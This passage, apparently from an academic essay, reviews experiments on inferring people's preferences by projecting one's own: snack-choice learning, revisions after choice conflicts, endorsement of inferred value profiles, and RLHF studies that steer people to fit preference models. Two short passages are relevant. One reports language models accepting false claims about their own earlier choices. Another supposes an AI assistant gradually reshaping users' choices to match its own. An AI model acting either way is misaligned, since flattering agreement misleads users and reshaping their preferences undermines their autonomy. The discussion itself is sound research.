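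Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, came close to this comparison. They asked 31 hungry people to bid for snacks and to choose one snack from each of 20 pairs. Each person then had to learn which snack in each pair an earlier participant had chosen. Each pair came up 30 times, and after each guess a computer indicated the right answer 80% of the time and the wrong one otherwise. People did better on pairs where they shared the other participant's preference. The difference was largest at the start but remained at the end.

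Another 30 people did the same task without knowing that the answers were someone else's choices. Their own preferences influenced their guesses too, so some of the apparent projection may be a general tendency to favour things one likes.

Tarantola and colleagues then simulated learners to test whether relying on one's own taste helps predict someone else's. In the best case, using one's own preferences as a prior made the first guess 7.2 percentage points more accurate than starting with no expectation. The advantage disappeared as the learner received more feedback. When the researchers replaced the real preferences with random ones, so that one person's taste gave no information about another's, using one's own preferences made the guesses worse.

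A learner with no expectations is a weak baseline, however, and the paper's counts allow a rough comparison with a stronger one. Across both groups, someone who always guessed her own favourite would have been right on the first guess about 59% of the time, compared with about 63% for someone who always guessed the snack that most other participants preferred. With only 61 participants, this difference could be due to chance. But using one's own taste may help simply because most people share the majority's taste. None of the five models Tarantola and colleagues compare uses popularity alone.

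*How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, a study of choices between earlier and later rewards, uses a model to explain how people learn about their own tastes from others. The same model can be used to calculate how much one's own taste helps in guessing another person's. It treats the two tastes as independent draws from the same population, with variance σ² around an unknown average. An observer that knows only its own taste should use that as its guess, with an expected squared error of 2σ², because either person may be far from the average. If the observer knows the population average, it should guess that instead, which reduces the expected squared error to σ², and its own taste provides no further information.

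On this model, the self-derived prior substitutes for population data, and the observer should drop it once the data are available. The observer's own case would still help if the observer and the other person resembled each other more than they resembled the rest of the population, perhaps because they had the same parents or teacher. Researchers could test this by making two predictions about each person from the population data, adding the observer's own case to one and a randomly chosen stranger's case to the other. The two predictions would be equally flexible, and the self-derived prior would be justified only if the one using the observer's case were more accurate.

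It is also unclear how much people use their own preferences in this way. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), 73 people alternated between making choices and predicting another person's, and the study modeled both roles with the same eight parameters. Correlations between people's own parameters and those they attributed to others ranged from −0.09 to 0.20, and none differed reliably from zero. The study found no evidence of projection, though with 73 people it could easily have missed a weak tendency. Evidence for or against projection would show only how people form expectations, not whether those expectations are correct.

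### Matching internal mechanisms

Two agents can behave alike for different reasons until someone changes the conditions. In an example from Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, 15 language models chose the better of two AI-written responses and explained why. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time.

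In another version, the models' first answers contained only their choice, with no explanation. DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six models still detected nearly every false claim. Wu concludes that some models had been comparing the claim with their own explanations, while others had gone back to the original responses. If one of the six models had assumed that DeepSeek-R1 worked the same way it did, it would have predicted DeepSeek-R1's behaviour very well until the explanations were missing.

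In people, response times can help separate mechanisms. In the study by Tarantola and colleagues, participants' own preferences might have affected which answer they expected, or given their preferred snack a head start in each decision. A model with both effects best predicted their choices and response times. But the researchers fitted the same model structure to everyone and let only the parameter values vary, so they assumed rather than tested that participants shared a mechanism.

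A close match between mechanisms would be the best evidence for p_k = p_o, because it would also give some reason to expect similar behaviour in situations nobody has tried. But it would not show which parts of the mechanism are errors. For example, the head start given to one's own favourite seems like a bias, since it persists however much evidence people have about the other person's taste. Yet it slightly improved accuracy in the simulations, because people's tastes overlap and a random slip towards one's own favourite was more likely to be right than wrong.

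### Whether people revise their choices

One way to find out whether a tendency is a mistake is to point it out to the person and see whether she changes her mind. Someone could show Nora that her choice of £10 today conflicts with her own earlier plans. Switching to the £13 would seem to support Finn, and keeping the £10 would seem to support Grace.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) used this method to study gambles. They asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted certain rules to make choices for them. One rule would choose A over C for anyone who preferred A to B and B to C. People accepted rules like this about 85% of the time and reversed versions about 10% of the time, which suggests that they were not just agreeing to everything.

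The participants then chose between gambles themselves and often broke the rules they had accepted. When the researchers showed them these conflicts, the participants changed their choices to follow the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck regard the choices that participants changed as mistakes.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the procedure and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They left out the reversed rules, which might have made the ordinary ones look more attractive. They let people reconsider all their choices, including those that did not conflict with a rule they had accepted. They also showed what both gambles would pay in the same circumstances, as in this example:

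| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30. The first offers a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second only 58%, so the first is better by a standard rule of rational choice. But someone who takes the first has a 20% chance of getting nothing when the second would have paid €30, and a person who hates such regret might deliberately choose the second. In an earlier experiment with smaller payments, 42% of 90 people chose the second.

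Herweg and colleagues count a violation as intentional if the person keeps breaking the rule and finally rejects it. About 70% of the violations they could clearly interpret were intentional, and the rest were mistakes. For the rule in the example, however, they did not find significantly more intentional violations than mistakes. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, people who resolved a conflict by changing either their choice or the rule kept the rule 78% of the time. The two studies used somewhat different rules and ways of counting, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that whether a choice looks like a mistake depends partly on how researchers ask people to reconsider it.

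Nielsen and Rehbeck trust the revised choices because people have more information when they make them. This is convincing when the new information corrects a false belief, such as a misreading of the odds, but less so when people learn only that they have broken a rule, which they may have good reasons to reject. In a shorter online study, Nielsen and Rehbeck also found that people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to revise their choices to follow the rule. These people may have made more careless mistakes to begin with, or they may have deferred more readily to a rule the researchers presented.

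Observing how people revise their choices after an explanation can test both parts of the self-derived prior. An observer could go through the same explanation as the other person, see whether it changed its own choice, and predict the same result for the other person. If such predictions succeeded for many tendencies, they would support the claim that the two decide alike. They would support the observer's division between values and errors only if considered choices reveal values better than first choices do. That assumption is normative, since the sign-flipped account of Nora predicts her revisions equally well.

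### Whether people endorse the inferred values

An observer could describe what it thinks a person values and ask her whether the description is right, instead of watching what she changes. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, each making 20 choices. In two of the three conditions, people saw three inferences about themselves after each choice, such as that they liked films with emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each inference, and the other could change its strength on a five-point scale that, for films, ran from "skip" to "love".

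The researchers then fitted two models to each person's choices, one that used these edits and one that did not. Participants compared the two preference profiles and rated a prediction from each model. Positive numbers in the table mean the model that used the edits did better.

| Task and type of edit | Change in held-out accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for the profile | Difference in prediction ratings |
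|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, change the strength | +2.3 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, change the strength | +2.6 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

People preferred the edited profiles in all four cases, but when they could only keep or remove inferences about films, the edits did not improve accuracy, which fell by 0.7 points, a change indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that people can endorse an edited description of themselves that predicts their choices no better than the unedited one. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers retuned the models before measuring accuracy, while participants had judged profiles made with the original settings. Participants had also just helped to write the profiles they preferred and may have recognised their own edits, which would make their approval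 weak evidence that the profiles were right.

Alternatively, the profiles could be accurate and the choices mistaken, and no experiment that measures only choices and approval can rule this out.

*AI and My Values* (2026) reports a comparison that avoids the problem of authorship. Participants saw two charts of their values without knowing which was which. One came from their answers to an established questionnaire, and the other from a language model's reading of their conversations with it. 75% of participants found the questionnaire chart more accurate, and 25% chose the model's. The two charts agreed moderately, with a correlation of about 0.58. Some who preferred the questionnaire chart said that their conversations had covered too little of their lives. Those who chose the model's chart preferred a machine's inference to their own answers. If endorsement is the standard, their questionnaire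 answers were less accurate than their later judgement of the charts, though both were self-reports.

People may also endorse the opposite of what they chose, as they did in the experiments with swapped photographs. Wu adapted that method to AI-written responses, with 50 people and four swaps each. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 people missed all four. One participant had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as specific and accurate, though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

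As with the faces, these preferences were probably weak. Some people also gave reasons that fit their original choice, so they may have remembered more than they reported. But Wu cites other studies in which swapping people's choices affected what they later chose and how they intended to vote. Asking people to endorse an inferred value may therefore change their values as well as measure them.

None of these studies uses a profile based on an observer's own case. In a fair test of the self-derived prior, a person would compare two unedited profiles of her values, one inferred by projection and one from population data, without knowing the source of either. If she reliably preferred the projected profile, that would support the observer's account of her values, assuming people generally endorse what they value.

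### Agreement among interpreters

Several observers could interpret the same person independently and compare their conclusions. Their agreement is stronger evidence if their errors are unrelated. Suppose three observers must say whether Alice wants money or wants Bob, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If their errors are unrelated, they will all be right 34.3% of the time and all be wrong 2.7% of the time, so when they agree, they have about a 93% chance of being right. But if all three rely on the same assumption, which has a 70% chance of being correct, they will always agree and be right only 70% of the time.

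The observers should therefore have different accounts of themselves. Ann, Ben and Cleo do, and they reach three different conclusions about how much Dev values tea over coffee, so at least two of them must be wrong. Ann may still be right, but the disagreement counts against a general policy of interpreting others by one's own case, because when people who decide very differently follow that policy and reach different conclusions, most of them must be wrong.

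Agreement between people who describe themselves differently would not straightforwardly support the self-derived prior either. If Ann and Cleo reached the same conclusion about Dev despite their different accounts of themselves, they must have relied on something other than projection, such as a shared understanding of what people generally want. Their agreement could be good evidence about Dev, at least for someone who trusts that understanding, even if Dev doesn't make decisions the way either of them does.

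### Agents with known goals

When researchers give an agent its goal, they can check directly whether an observer infers it correctly. They could build agents that decide in various ways and have an observer infer their goals, first using its own planner and then using one based on data about other agents, to see which planner works better. The difference can be large. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, an observer with the wrong planner sometimes recovered less than a tenth of the available reward.

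The result of a trial with constructed agents depends on which agents the researchers include. Suppose that half of them pursue their goals competently and the other half are twins that behave identically but have the opposite goals. No observer could then identify more than half of the goals, on average. If the researchers leave out the twins, an observer that assumes competence will do well, but only because the researchers have made the same assumption. A successful trial supports the self-derived prior for people only if the mix of constructed agents resembles the mix of people, and the mix of people is what the observer was trying to learn.

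A more realistic test uses people who have been taught a goal. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) taught participants the scoring of a simple driving game. A vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared pairs of short paths. One path might have earned more points so far, while the other followed the best route to the destination. Someone judging by points earned will prefer the first, and someone judging by the quality of the decisions will prefer the second. Since everyone had learned the same scoring, two people could have the same goal and still prefer different paths.

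### Making people fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to improve *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), not to test projection. In RLHF, developers train an AI system on people's choices between examples of its behaviour. The algorithm has to assume some rule by which people turn what they value into choices. Researchers usually look for a rule that describes people better, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence people to choose as the algorithm assumes they do.

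They used three methods: showing participants how each path scored under the rule, training participants to apply it, and only rewording the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Control groups received none of these.

| Method | People per group | Fit to the points-earned rule | Fit to the good-decisions rule |
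|---|---|---|---|
| Show the scores | 39–43 | Improved | Improved |
| Train people | 10 | Improved | Improved |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | Improved | No clear change |
| Reword the question | 9 | Improved | No reliable change |

Most of the groups were small, but each participant compared dozens of paths, and training and showing the scores both had clear effects. Rewording had weaker effects that were harder to control. In a version of the game with an element of chance, the researchers designed one question to steer people towards a third rule, but it reliably moved them only towards the good-decisions rule.

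A good fit may therefore reflect someone's influence on how the person chooses. An AI assistant that assumed its users chose as it did could ask them questions in its own terms and explain its way of comparing options, gradually making their choices easier to predict from its own. Even success in an unfamiliar setting would not rule this out, since the training carried over to a new game. To find out whether people decided like the assistant to begin with, researchers would have to record their choices before they used it and compare them with people who never did.

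Better fit also did not guarantee better inference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge by points earned, and their choices then matched that rule more closely. But an algorithm that assumed the rule learned the game's true rewards comparatively poorly from those choices, which the researchers attribute to a difficulty in recovering rewards under that rule. They could detect the problem only because they already knew the true rewards.

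"Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF" says that its methods change how people express their preferences without changing their reward function. This is plausible in a game where participants were taught the scoring. Outside the laboratory, an observer would have no independent record of what people valued before the training, and could not tell whether it had changed their values or only how they chose.

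### What would count against the prior

A failed prediction can mean that the other person decides differently or that the observer has misdescribed itself. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring the observer's planner in experiments instead of relying on its own description. If a prior based on the measured planner still predicted worse than one based on a random stranger, the error would be in assuming that others decide as the observer does.

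A result that would count against the observer's division between values and errors is harder to specify. Suppose Nora understood Finn's objection to her impatience, kept choosing the £10, and endorsed a profile that listed a special concern for today among her values. Most people would take this as strong evidence against Finn. He could reply that her impatience had distorted her reflection too, but he would then have to name a result that would change his mind or accept that his view of Nora does not depend on evidence about her.

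| Test | What it can support | What it assumes | What would count against the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction in unfamiliar settings | Similar decision process | Nobody has trained the person to fit | She does something that the observer's planner cannot produce |
| Comparison with a population prior | Similar decision process | Both priors are equally flexible | The observer's own case helps no more than a stranger's |
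| Matching internal mechanisms | Similar decision process | Researchers have identified the parts that matter | The two agents diverge when researchers remove an input |
| Revision after information or reflection | Both | Considered choices reveal values | She knowingly keeps what the observer calls an error |
| Endorsement | Values-rationality split | People endorse what they value | She prefers a profile from another source without knowing where it came from |
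| Agreement among interpreters | Values-rationality split | Their shared understanding of values is sound | Interpreters with different self-models each follow their own case and disagree |
| Agents with known goals | Both, for those agents | The agents resemble the people of interest | Another prior recovers the goals better |
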